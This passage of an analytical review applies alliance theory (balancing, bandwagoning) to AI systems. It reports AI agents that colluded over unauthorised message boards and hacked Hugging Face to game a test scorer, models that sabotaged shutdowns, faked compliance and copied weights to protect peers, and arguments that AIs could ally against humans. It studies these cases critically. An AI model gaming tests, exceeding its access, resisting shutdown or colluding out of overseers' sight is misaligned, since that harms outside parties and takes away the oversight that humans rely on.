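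Infant mortality in the threatened state appears only in the equation for alliances. Separating the effect of an alliance from the effect of hidden causes requires a variable that influences whether a state has allies and affects conflict only in that way. The argument for using infant mortality is that a government under pressure to improve public services may rely on allies so that it can spend less on its army. Campbell adds income per person and recent civil war to both equations, because either could connect infant mortality to conflict.

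The weakest part of the design is its assumption that infant mortality affects the risk of attack only through alliances. High infant mortality often accompanies weak government, and a neighbour may see a weak government as an easy target. Controlling for income and civil war accounts for some of that weakness but probably not all of it. If the assumption fails, the estimate of no effect may be wrong. The average effect could also be near zero because alliances deter some challengers and provoke others.

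Campbell tried several mathematical descriptions of how the hidden causes might be related, fitting each to 70% of the pairs and testing it on the other 30%. The best improved on the worst by 9.6% on a standard score for predicting rare events. It implies that hidden causes that make alliances more likely also tend to make disputes more likely. We would expect this if states ally when they fear an attack, so it somewhat supports balancing against threat. But many kinds of hidden cause could produce the same pattern, and Campbell chose the description largely because it predicted well.

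Campbell's main result, that alliances have little effect on later disputes, would help researchers count balancing if it held. Those who measure threat by disputes would have less reason to worry that successful alliances had prevented disputes and so hidden the threats that led states to form those alliances.

### One treaty and many pairs

Statistical models of pairs of states usually assume that each pair adds separate information. When 12 states founded NATO in 1949, they created 66 allied pairs with one treaty. If the treaty was a single decision, treating the pairs as independent makes the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, about eight times too small (the square root of 66). Finland's accession in 2023 created another 30 pairs, although Finland did not decide on each ally separately.

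Researchers can correct the standard errors for pairs that share a treaty or a member, which makes the estimated uncertainty more realistic, but NATO's founding still counts 66 times in the estimate itself. Counting each treaty or accession once avoids this but loses information about individual pairs. In 2010, Paul Poast proposed comparing groups of states that formed an alliance with groups that could have but didn't. Because 20 states can form more than a million groups of two or more, a researcher has to use a sample of the groups that never allied.

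Researchers also use network models to study how one alliance affects others. In an exponential random graph model, the researcher treats all the alliances in a year as one network and tests whether certain patterns occur more often than expected from the states' other characteristics. One such pattern is a triangle, in which two allies of the same state also ally with each other. If triangles are unusually common, some pairs may have allied because they had the same ally, and a researcher who models each pair separately could mistake this for a shared response to threat.

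Networks also describe alliances that do not form two neat sides. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) argues for studying alliances as networks rather than coalitions, and combines decisions to ally, attack and trade in a single model. In 1914, Italy had a defence pact with Germany and a looser agreement with Russia. A network can include both agreements, whereas sorting states into coalitions means putting Italy on one side.

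Campbell (2019), in *Measuring and Assessing Latent Variation in Alliance Design and Objectives*, uses a network model to look for different reasons to ally. It takes each state together with its allies over time and groups states whose alliances have a similar structure. Campbell expects four roles, depending on whether a state wants to shape the international order or has narrower aims, and whether it relies mainly on combined military strength or on institutions:

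| | Military strength | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape or preserve an order** | Balancer | Reformer |
| **Narrower aims** | Aggregator | Consolidator |

Campbell found that states ally for security, but also frequently to strengthen economic or political ties or to promote domestic reform. The mix of purposes varied by historical period. The Organization of American States, for example, first served to counter Soviet expansion in the western hemisphere, then turned towards political and economic liberalisation after the Cold War.

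The model handles dependence between pairs of states better than it identifies balancing. It can group states by the structure of their alliances, but a researcher still has to judge which role each group represents. A state that allies against a dangerous neighbour without wanting to shape a wider order could count as an aggregator in this model, though Walt would call it a balancer.

### Comparing the results

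| Test | Response measured | Data, unit and denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeney and Fritz | Alliance with another great power | Great powers' alliances | Interests explain alliances, including some with the stronger side |
| *Dangerous balances, 1816–1989* | Use of alliances before a war | Great powers likely to fight one another, 1816–1989 | They generally restrained stronger third parties and added weaker allies |
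| Johnson | A defence commitment that applies against the challenger | ATOP treaties; threatened states and possible challengers | Threatened states seek allies |
| Edry and colleagues | New alliances, by type of promise | Alliance formation, 1946–2009 | Foreign threats encourage defence pacts; internal threats encourage other types |
| Campbell on conflict | A defence commitment, then a dispute | ATOP treaties and dispute data; directed pairs in each year, 1816–2000 | Alliances neither deter nor provoke attacks |
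| Campbell on networks | The structure of a state's alliances | Each state and its allies over time | States ally for security, but also for economic ties and reform |

Johnson's result is compatible with the network study because threat can make alliances more likely even if many alliances have other causes. The network study would conflict with the claim that most alliances are responses to threats, but Johnson's result does not establish that claim.

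The choice of threatening power can also reverse the label for a single alliance. *Revisiting the Bandwagoning Hypothesis* (Carter 2022) looks at small states that join revisionist powers. A scholar who regarded the Soviet Union as the revisionist power in the Cold War could record Cuba's alignment with it as bandwagoning. Cuba was balancing by Waltz's definition, because it sided with the weaker superpower. It was also balancing by Walt's definition if it mainly feared the United States.

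The count depends just as much on whether a study covers all states or only great powers. In the 1914 figures, Germany was the strongest state in Europe. Britain, France and Russia had agreements with one another that a scholar could count as balancing, and Austria-Hungary, Italy and Romania had defence pacts with Germany. The other 13 states had no alliance with Germany or Russia. Balancers therefore made up 16% of the states other than Germany (3 of 19), but 60% of the other great powers (3 of 5). If the scholar measures threat instead of power, Austria-Hungary also counts as a balancer because it feared Russia, and the share among those great powers rises to 80%.

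## What AI systems have done when they could act together

The counts of balancing all concern governments. Evidence about AI systems is newer, and there is much less of it. It comes mainly from one large incident in July 2026 and a few experiments in which language models (AI systems that produce text) chose whether to ally with, attack or protect one another. A researcher who uses this evidence has to make the same coding choices as a historian, and must also decide whether the parties are separate at all, which is rarely in question with states.

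### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long computer tasks without step-by-step supervision. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a practice target by using a particular flaw in the target's software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Over the next few days, many of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

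OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by the research nonprofit METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that searched most actively for cheats usually had one of these tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents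 could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The investigators also had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one reason possible per agent. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 said they hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 said another agent had assigned them the work, and 21 said they wanted to help their peers. None of the seven categories was resistance to humans or fear of being shut down.

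These records are better than a diplomatic archive in one respect, because agents write out their reasoning before they act, and these agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it. Stalin knew that others would read his remarks to the British ambassador in 1940. But the investigators could not read millions of words in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted an agent's point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage.

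### How to classify the 700

Humans were the stronger party, since OpenAI could end the agents' runs and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Whether AI systems that combine against dominant humans count as balancing depends on which definition the coder applies.

| Coding rule | Classification of the 700 agents |
|---|---|
| Any joint action against human interests is balancing | Balancing |
| Balancing means joining the weaker side against the stronger (Waltz) | Balancing, if OpenAI and Hugging Face count as one human side |
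| Balancing means allying against a threat (Walt) | Not balancing, because the recorded motives concern a test score |
| Joining a side for gain is bandwagoning (Schweller) | Bandwagoning with the other agents |

Coding the third row as balancing, with disqualification as the threat, would stretch the term in the way Sartori warned about. A coder could argue that it does not matter that the check did not exist, because the agents feared disqualification and Walt's theory concerns perceived threats. But by that standard, pupils who share exam answers are balancing against the examiner. The word would still suggest self-defence but would no longer require any danger to the party's existence.

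Brooks and Wohlforth's test for soft balancing gives the same result as Walt's definition, because the agents would presumably have wanted a passing score just as much from a weak company as from a strong one.

Schweller's categories fit the timing better. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose rapidly to more than 90%. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task's intended scope, but wrote that its "peers" were "doing it" and that it should continue. The rise looks like agents joining a side because it was succeeding, though the breakthrough also gave every agent a better practical reason to think the attack would help. The closest historical parallel may be the League of Cambrai, which also formed for gain.

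The incident was serious even though the motive was modest. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, thought it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Counted as an act, it is strong evidence that agents can organise an attack against their developer's wishes. But it provides almost no evidence about whether AI systems band together because humans threaten them, since answering that question requires counting motives.

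### Agents that did not join

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board took no part in the attack, but most of them probably never decided against it. The board was active for more than two days before the main attack began, and some agents had finished by then. It is fairer to count only the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined.

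| Agents in the denominator | Share that joined |
|---|---|
| The 533 already on the board for at least four hours | Over 90% |
| All that used the board, about 1,200 | About 58% |
| All that OpenAI launched, in the tens of thousands | 3.5% or less, if there were at least 20,000 |

The last figure would overstate restraint, because most of the agents never found the board. The first understates it, because many agents came across the board while looking for ways to cheat, so the 533 include few that were simply following instructions. Walt's sample of threatened states has a similar problem.

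The number of participants also depends on a coding rule. Wijk and colleagues counted agents that attacked Hugging Face's systems and agents whose work clearly served the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. Some participated only briefly. A coder who counted only agents that broke into something themselves would report fewer than 700.

The investigators describe one agent that called the attack malicious and refused to take part. In the terms scholars use for states, that agent was hiding, since it neither joined the others nor acted against them. Another agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials, so it counts as one of the attackers.

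An agent could have sided with the humans by warning them. Between three and six agents considered this, but none did it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to reach anyone, though they did not look for one. The transcripts therefore show that no agent sided with the humans, but not that hundreds considered doing so and decided against it.

Even a warning would be hard to classify. An agent might report an attack because its training had inclined it to follow its developer's wishes, not because it feared humans or hoped for a reward. Walt and Schweller define bandwagoning differently, but both assume that a party joins the stronger side to serve its own aims. Neither wrote his definition for a case in which the stronger side had already shaped those aims.

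### One party or several hundred

About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident was a coalition of about 700 if each copy counts as a party, and a coalition of two if each model does. If the developer counts as the party, the incident was a large-scale malfunction of one company's product and not an alliance.

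The case for treating the copies as separate rests on how they behaved. Each had its own task, budget and record of events, and they sometimes clashed. One complained, in the investigators' paraphrase, that someone "reckless or malign" had overwritten its work. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had written them. They also negotiated, assigned work and vetoed one another's plans. According to Mother Jones, David Rein, a METR employee who did not work on the report, called them "a complex mini-society of AIs".

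Other behaviour is much less like that of states. The investigators did not notice any free-riding, the equivalent of buck-passing, which is a common reason coalitions of states fail. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from the result. "We should obey collective," one wrote. Waltz's prediction applies only to units that wish to survive, and a coalition whose members volunteer to be expendable does not obviously meet that condition.

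However, the volunteers often gave up little, because they had used most of their budget or believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. One reasoned that its own prospects were "already near zero". Another abandoned a risky experiment minutes before submitting its answer, because the danger to its own task outweighed the likely benefit. The agents' concern for the group may also have come from training. One OpenAI researcher said that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators had no mandate to examine this possibility.

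The shared origin matters for the statistics too. If *n* decisions have an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the choices of 533 agents have a correlation of only 0.1, they provide about as much information as the choices of 10 independent agents. These agents were copies of one model reading the same messages, so the correlation was probably higher, and a participation rate of over 90% is weak evidence of what a differently trained model would do. The same problem arises, less severely, with NATO's founding, where one treaty created 66 allied pairs.

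There is stronger evidence that the models tend to communicate with each other than that they tend to attack, because the communication happened more than once, though only among models from the same company. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI wiped one such board on 6 July, and within two days agents in the new test had created two more. The agents that created the second did not know about the first.

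### Choosing allies in games and scenarios

Some researchers have asked AI models to make the choices that alliance theories describe, in experiments that can be run many times. Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, suits these experiments because its seven players negotiate, then move at the same time, and can break their promises.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested language models in the version of the board game Diplomacy that allows free conversation. Over eight games per model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest average share of its promises, 35.2%, and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 broke the largest, 51.2%. By comparison, Leeds, Long and Mitchell found that states broke about 25% of their alliance commitments, though breaking a treaty can harm a government far more than breaking a promise harms a player in a game. The promises that models broke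 most often were to support another player or to join an attack, which are the ones that matter most to a coalition.

Kimi-K2 played aggressively against weaker opponents and with restraint against stronger ones. A coder might call that restraint hiding or accommodation, but hardly balancing. Models that gained a dominant position increasingly saw every other player as an enemy. That suspicion would make sense if the others tended to unite against a leader, but it does not show that they did. To measure balancing, a researcher would have to record which players cooperated against the leader on each turn, then compare how often they did so with how often they cooperated when nobody was ahead.

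The models in these games played European powers, so they could not choose to side with humans against other AI systems. AI systems that play against people come closer to having that choice. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects expert players' accounts of Diplodocus and Cicero, two Meta systems from 2022. Diplodocus played a version of the game without conversation, where players signal their intentions through moves. As Germany, usually an army-based power, it built ships early and committed so fully to its preferred alliance that one expert found the strategy uncomfortable to copy. Cicero negotiated with human players in ordinary language. Meta built both systems to do well at the game, and both sought human allies when that helped. The players' accounts describe how the systems sought allies but not how often.

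*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests preferences more directly. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI gave seven models 400 foreign-policy scenarios, 100 of them about alliances. In each alliance scenario, a model advised a state either to balance or to follow one alternative, which could be bandwagoning, buck-passing or seeking more power for itself. The models' recommendations varied on alliances, though less than on escalation and intervention.

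The design would make any rate of balancing in the answers hard to compare with the rate among real states. Every alliance scenario paired balancing with one of three alternatives, so a model choosing at random would have balanced half the time. The definition of balancing included rearmament, and hiding was not among the four strategies. The researchers also turned the 400 scenarios into 66,473 questions by swapping in different countries, which added many answers but few new situations.

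Training on human history is a greater problem for this test than for the others. Language models learn from text that includes textbooks presenting balancing as the normal response to a rising power, so a model that recommends balancing may be repeating Waltz. Counting its answers as evidence for the theory would then be circular. The models were also advising governments and had nothing at stake. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so their answers are weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

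In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) made the models parties to the conflict. In each round, each agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent did best by attacking while the others held back and worst by holding back while another attacked. Peace was better for everyone than a mutual attack. Each of four models played 20 games under each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games.

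| Condition | Games ending in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents told that there are exactly ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents able to exchange messages | 42.5% |

The agents had equal positions, so there was no stronger party to balance against. There was also no human side to join. In the three-agent game an attack had no particular target, so two agents that attacked at the same time were not necessarily allies. Adding the third agent may not have made the others much more hostile. If each agent attacks independently with a probability of 41%, war follows in 65% of games with two agents and 79% of games with three. The second figure is close to the observed 81.3%. This is only a rough check, because the models differed greatly in how readily they attacked and often attacked together.

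Exchanging messages helped the agents in Chupilkin's game avoid hurting each other, which was the only harm they could do. In the July incident, the agents in ExploitGym shared an obstacle, and communication made it possible for them to attack someone else. Communication seems to have helped the agents reach a shared goal in both cases, but neither goal was protection from a stronger party. Chupilkin cautions that the behaviour in the game reflects the models' training and instructions and may not generalise to states.

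### Protecting another model

An experiment on loyalty comes closer to testing whether AI systems will side with each other against humans. Researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses gave models tasks in which following a human instruction would shut down another AI system. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

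*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which reports the experiment, found that every model tested acted to protect the other system in at least some cases. Some models introduced deliberate errors into their work, disabled the shutdown process, pretended to comply, or copied the other model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another location. A news summary, *Berkeley Study*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash tampered with a peer's shutdown settings 99.7% of the time. That figure is second-hand and covers only one model and one kind of sabotage, so it should not be generalized to other models.

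In this scenario humans were the stronger party, and a model could side with them simply by following instructions. The unit of analysis was one model's conduct in one run. Every model balanced if any act on behalf of the weaker side against the stronger counts, but none did if balancing requires an alliance, because the protected system need not promise or do anything in return. The nearest equivalent between states is a one-sided guarantee, which the original Correlates of War rules exclude.

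The motive is unclear. Fortune (2026) reports several explanations the researchers consider possible. The models may be imitating human texts, in which people protect family, friends and even strangers. They may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or show "something resembling AI solidarity". Only solidarity would give much reason to expect AI systems to side with each other against humans, since a model with a general aversion to harm should protect humans too. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the threatened AI system with a human employee or an ordinary database and comparing how often the model disobeys.

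| Evidence | Stronger party | Could the system side with humans? | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 incident | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes, by refusing or reporting, though no reporting channel was obvious | An agent |
| *Democratizing Diplomacy* | Whichever player led | No | A promise or a game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Usually a rising or aggressive state | No, because there was no AI side to oppose | An answer to a scenario |
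| Chupilkin | None | No | A game |
| *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* | The humans giving instructions | Yes, by following the instruction | One model's run |

Only the first and last rows involve a choice between humans and other AI systems, and neither shows several independently developed systems facing a common threat. An experiment to test that situation would need models from different developers, a way for them to communicate, and an easy way to report the others or stay out. It would also need a version without the threat, since agents in the July incident cooperated readily without one. There would still be few independent parties. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* names eight models, but they come from only six developers, and all learned from much the same human writing.

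## Forecasts that AI systems would ally against humans

Forecasts that AI systems would ally against humans rest mainly on argument and historical analogy. Many of the arguments respond to a proposal that people control AI systems by having them supervise each other and rewarding each one for exposing the others' plots. The proposal is meant for a situation in which several developers build very capable systems at about the same time and cannot tell whether any of them is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended. It assumes that if the systems' goals conflict with humans' goals, they probably conflict with one another's too.

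Thane Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that the systems would ally anyway. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities.) His argument requires only that the systems can reach agreements more easily with each other than with humans, even if they feel no mutual loyalty.

### Negotiating without humans

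Ruthenis begins with some more familiar arguments that he finds plausible but unnecessary. One concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He expects systems far more intelligent than humans to converge on the same methods of reasoning, because some methods are better than others. Each system could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. A system that decided to betray the rest would have to expect them to do the same, so all of them would cooperate without communicating. Humans could not take part because they reason differently and could not predict what the systems would do.

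Similar reasoning may not be enough for this, because two systems that use the same methods can still choose differently if one is much stronger and has less to lose by betrayal.

Ruthenis also suggests that the systems could inspect one another's code and build a successor whose goals are a weighted combination of theirs. After they had removed the humans, the successor would divide the gains as agreed. Humans could not join this agreement, because his scenario assumes they have not learned to specify their own values or to check whether a system shares them. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also raises the possibility of a joint successor, and adds that AI systems might fuse their minds to avoid losses from competition. Waltz's theory is little help here, because a system that accepts such a successor has put its goals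 ahead of its own survival.

His main argument is more general. He points out that powerful parties who hate each other often exploit weaker ones together, and gives the examples of oligarchs, senior executives and rival colonial powers. He thinks they can do this because they communicate with each other faster and more fully than with the weak, which gives them more chances to protect their interests in negotiations and gradually shifts the outcome in their favour.

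Ruthenis illustrates this with a tribe visited by two industrial nations that are old enemies. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is sensible, and the nation considers it. But the two nations meet each other much more often than they meet the tribe, and they use hints about the offer to gain an advantage in their other disputes, so both soon know about the scheme. The targeted nation then makes a better counter-offer, and the two agree to exploit the tribe together. Humans who tried to play AI systems off against each other would be in the tribe's position, offering one system a small reward while the other systems offered it a share of everything humans own.

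AI systems may well have better ways to communicate among themselves. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) predicts that they will exchange neural representations directly. One system could send another something like a function for recognising a complicated concept, instead of reducing the concept to a word. But systems from different developers would need a common format, since each model learns its own internal representations. AI systems also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may understand humans much better than the two nations understood the tribe.

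Good communication also does not make anyone keep an agreement. The European governments that went to war in 1914 had ambassadors in one another's capitals, and several of their monarchs were cousins.

One commenter under Ruthenis's post doubted that the systems would have a chance to conspire, because engineers could give each one a short request with only the necessary information, then erase its memory of the task. A system might assess a patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the safety of a building, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. This would make a conspiracy much harder, but developers have also built agents that work for days on one task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had time to create message boards and divide up the work.

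### What colonial powers did

Another commenter objected that Ruthenis had the history wrong, because industrial nations fought one another for colonies, with "very little inter-colonizer cooperation", and different tribes took different sides. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off. The commenter answered that outcomes varied greatly, that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and that the choice of colonial ally probably mattered.

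Both descriptions fit part of the record, because colonial powers often fought with local allies and then made peace without them. Many Native American nations fought beside France in the Seven Years' War. France then gave Britain its claims to much of their land in the peace treaty of 1763, which was negotiated without them. Britain did much the same to its Native American allies in 1783, when it ceded the land south of the Great Lakes to the United States in a treaty that did not mention them.

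A count of wars would therefore show colonial powers divided, with local peoples on both sides, while a count of peace settlements would show the same powers agreeing at the expense of those peoples. The settlements are closer to what Ruthenis fears, but they also suggest that the weaker party can have real influence while the fighting lasts.

Colonial powers have also clearly acted together. In 1884–85 European governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa and invited no African ruler. In 1900 eight powers, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Japan, sent troops to suppress the Boxer uprising in China. These examples show that rivals can combine against a weaker party, but not how often they do. To estimate that, a historian would also need to know when rivals could have combined and did not, information that is also missing from Schweller's collection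 of states that joined others for gain.

### Coalitions that include humans

The commenter who disputed the colonial history also thought Ruthenis had answered the wrong argument. He expected some AI systems to be partly aligned with humans and so to have something in common. They could therefore form a coalition with humanity, and the misaligned systems might then form a weaker counter-coalition out of necessity. He compared this to the Second World War, in which he thought democracy united the Allies, while the Axis powers would have fought each other if they had won.

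The example does not fit the argument well, because the Soviet Union was one of the main Allies and was not a democracy. Britain and the United States worked with it because all three were at war with Germany, as Walt's theory would predict. If the wartime alliance is the right model, AI systems might side with humans without sharing any of their values, if they feared another system more than they feared humans. They might also abandon humans after the victory, much as the Allies fell out soon after the war.

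The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also see some reasons why humanity might be safer with many powerful AI systems than with one. In a draft paper on whether one superintelligent system or several will shape the future, they suppose that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of ending up with an aligned one. If a large population of systems survives, about 10% of them will be on humanity's side. Humans might also keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in world politics. But the two also warn that humans could become civilian casualties in a long war between AI systems.

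The thought experiment depends on the systems being independent. If each of 20 independent systems has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But if all 20 learned their goals from nearly the same training, they might all be aligned or all be misaligned. In that extreme case, the chance that humanity has even one ally is still 10%.

Others think AI systems will have different values from one another, as people do, and expect wars between mixed groups of humans and AI systems rather than a general conflict between humans and AI. A system that escaped from an American company, for example, might look for protection in North Korea. Human governments already have enemies, so they are unlikely to refuse every offer of help from an AI system, and a system with goals of its own has no particular reason to prefer other AI systems as partners.

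If this forecast is right, humans and AI systems would fight on both sides, and asking whether AI systems would ally against humans makes as little sense as asking whether cavalry would ally against infantry. A count of such a war would have to record each state and each AI system separately. Having AI systems on both sides would not necessarily protect humans, however. The AI systems fighting alongside humans might care little about which side won, and the colonial peace treaties show that the weaker members of both sides can suffer when their stronger partners make peace.

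### Goldstein's bargaining account

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein assumes that AI systems and humans are already on opposite sides and asks whether they would fight. He considers only AI systems roughly as powerful as humans, because a vastly stronger party has no need to bargain.

He uses a model that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides dispute resources worth 1 in total. Side A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would destroy a fraction *d* of the resources. War is then worth this much to each side, on average:

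A: *p*(1 − *d*)  
B: (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

If the sides are evenly matched and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.4 of the resources from fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4, and several such divisions exist because war would waste the remaining 0.2. On this model, most conflicts should end in a deal.

War becomes likely when the sides disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.56 from fighting. Together they want 1.12, which is more than there is to divide. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between humans and AI systems. Developers find it hard to measure what their systems can do, test scores do not translate into chances of victory, and neither side would have an earlier war to learn from. He also expects many people to assume that AI systems will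 always be obedient tools.

The sides may also be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Suppose that humans have a 60% chance of winning today but expect only a 20% chance in five years. War now is worth 0.48 to them, and war later is worth 0.16. The AI systems could offer humans half of everything today, but once they were stronger they could demand a new division that humans would have little power to refuse. Humans might therefore attack first, or the systems might attack because they expected humans to. Some compromises would themselves shift power, because a system becomes weaker if it accepts an off-switch and stronger if it wins the right to improve itself.

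Goldstein thinks a war between humans and AI systems would be hard to limit once it had begun. Human enemies can agree to spare cities or civilians because both sides have them. AI systems may have neither, so humans would have little to offer in exchange for the safety of their own cities and civilians.

Goldstein gives a stronger explanation of why two sides might fight than of why the sides would be humans and AI systems. He says his analysis applies equally to a single AI system, a swarm of identical ones, or a union of different ones. He describes how AI systems might come to act together, beginning with strikes against companies and moving on to pooled money, mutual protection and taxes. They could also fight without a government of their own, as rebels do in a civil war. But he does not estimate how likely any of this is.

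The model also gives a reason to doubt such an alliance, although Goldstein does not apply it this way. AI systems that planned to divide what humans own would have to trust one another to share it afterwards. They might struggle to measure one another's abilities, and one of them might improve suddenly after the victory. A weaker system should therefore worry that its strongest partner will take everything once the humans have gone. Waltz expects secondary states to avoid the stronger coalition for much the same reason. Ruthenis's joint successor would solve the problem only if the systems could verify its goals before they gave up their separate power.

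### How the definition changes the forecast

Whether an alliance counts as balancing or bandwagoning depends heavily on the balance of power. In an invented example, humans at first hold 40% of all capabilities, and four AI systems, A to D, hold 20%, 15%, 15% and 10%. Some years later, A holds 40%, B holds 20%, C and D hold 15% each, and humans hold 10%. In both periods the four systems ally against humans.

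| Definition | Humans hold 40% | System A holds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz: joining the weaker side against the strongest power | Balancing | Not balancing, because B, C and D have joined the strongest power |
| Walt: allying against the main threat | Balancing by each system that fears humans most | The same, but B, C and D now have more reason to fear A |
| Schweller: joining for gain | Bandwagoning by systems that join for a share of the spoils | The same, with A as the aggressor that the others follow |

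In the second period the alliance is closer to joint predation. Balance-of-power theory predicts that B, C and D would side with the humans, giving that coalition 60% against A's 40%. The theory also predicts that the AI systems would fear each other, so a forecaster who expects AI systems to dominate the world cannot also cite balancing as the reason they would unite against humans.

Even so, states have combined against weak neighbours. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, but they divided all of Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. The League of Cambrai, formed against Venice, broke up sooner. Within three years, Spain and the pope had allied with Venice against France, the league's strongest member. Humans facing a predatory alliance of AI systems would have to hope it broke up as quickly.

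Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's own model assumes that AI systems would be enemies from the start. The first system powerful enough to attack its rivals does so as soon as it can, and a rival survives only if it has already prepared a defence. One system is left if:

attack time < lag time + defence time

Lag time is how far the second system is behind the first. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a second system that is 10 days behind and needs 15 days to prepare its defence will survive. If it is 20 days behind, it will not survive, so there will be no second system to join an alliance. Ruthenis's argument depends on bargaining between the systems, which the model leaves out.

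The table simplifies the first period by treating humans as one party. If they belong to two hostile blocs with 25% and 15% of all capabilities, no party holds more than a third, the level above which Levy and Thompson found a strong tendency to balance. The order in which the systems join also matters. Once A, B and C have combined, they hold 50% against the humans' 40%, so D is joining the stronger side, which Waltz would call bandwagoning.

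Under Walt's definition, each system must be considered separately, because each may treat a different party as the greatest threat. For a system that runs on its developer's computers, that may be the developer, who can retrain or delete it. For another, it may be a rival that is better at breaking into computers, and for a system about to be replaced, it may be the successor. Proximity is the hardest of Walt's threat factors to apply because, as Goldstein points out, armies lose strength with distance, but a war with AI systems may have no equivalent effect. A system may also treat no party as a threat, if it places no value on continuing to run and has no goal that a shutdown would block.

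The definitions also have different implications for how humans could prevent an alliance. Goldstein proposes giving AI systems property rights, trading with them and letting them take part in democratic politics. If AI systems respond to threat, as Walt thinks states do, such measures should make them less likely to unite against humans. If they respond to the chance of gain, as Schweller's bandwagoners do, trade helps only while it is worth more to them than a share of the spoils. If they respond to power alone, the measures matter only if they change how strong each side is.

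### Which history to start from

Forecasters can take several starting probabilities from history, and their choice can reverse the forecast. None of the studies in the table concerns AI. The last two columns are inferences from how each study selected and classified its cases.

| Evidence base | Finding | Forecast it suggests | Condition for applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walt, Middle East, 1955–79 | The great majority of 86 alliance decisions were balancing | Most systems that take sides oppose humans | The systems see humans as their main threat |
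| Schroeder, Europe, 1648–1945 | Balancing was the exception, and hiding or joining was more common | Most systems keep working for humans or stay out | Each system is weak on its own and can stay out safely |
| Schweller, states that joined for gain | Bandwagoning was widespread, with no rate given | Systems join whichever side seems to be winning | The winner has something the systems want and can be trusted to share it |
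| Levy and Thompson, leading land powers | Great powers tended strongly to ally against a leader with a third or more of capabilities | Systems combine while humans are dominant | Humans act as one power, and each system is comparable to a great power |
| Levy and Thompson, leading sea powers | Great powers allied with the leader more often than against it | Systems side with humans | Human power threatens the systems as little as a distant navy threatens a state |
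| Kaufman and colleagues, systems outside modern Europe | One state came to dominate "over and over again" | Alliances against a dominant party often fail or form too late | The systems distrust one another, and the dominant party can exploit this |

The condition for the sea-power finding probably does not hold between humans and AI systems. A developer can change a system's goals by retraining it, much as an invading army, unlike a navy, can impose new institutions on a state. The land-power finding is therefore a better guide to how threatening humans might appear to AI systems.

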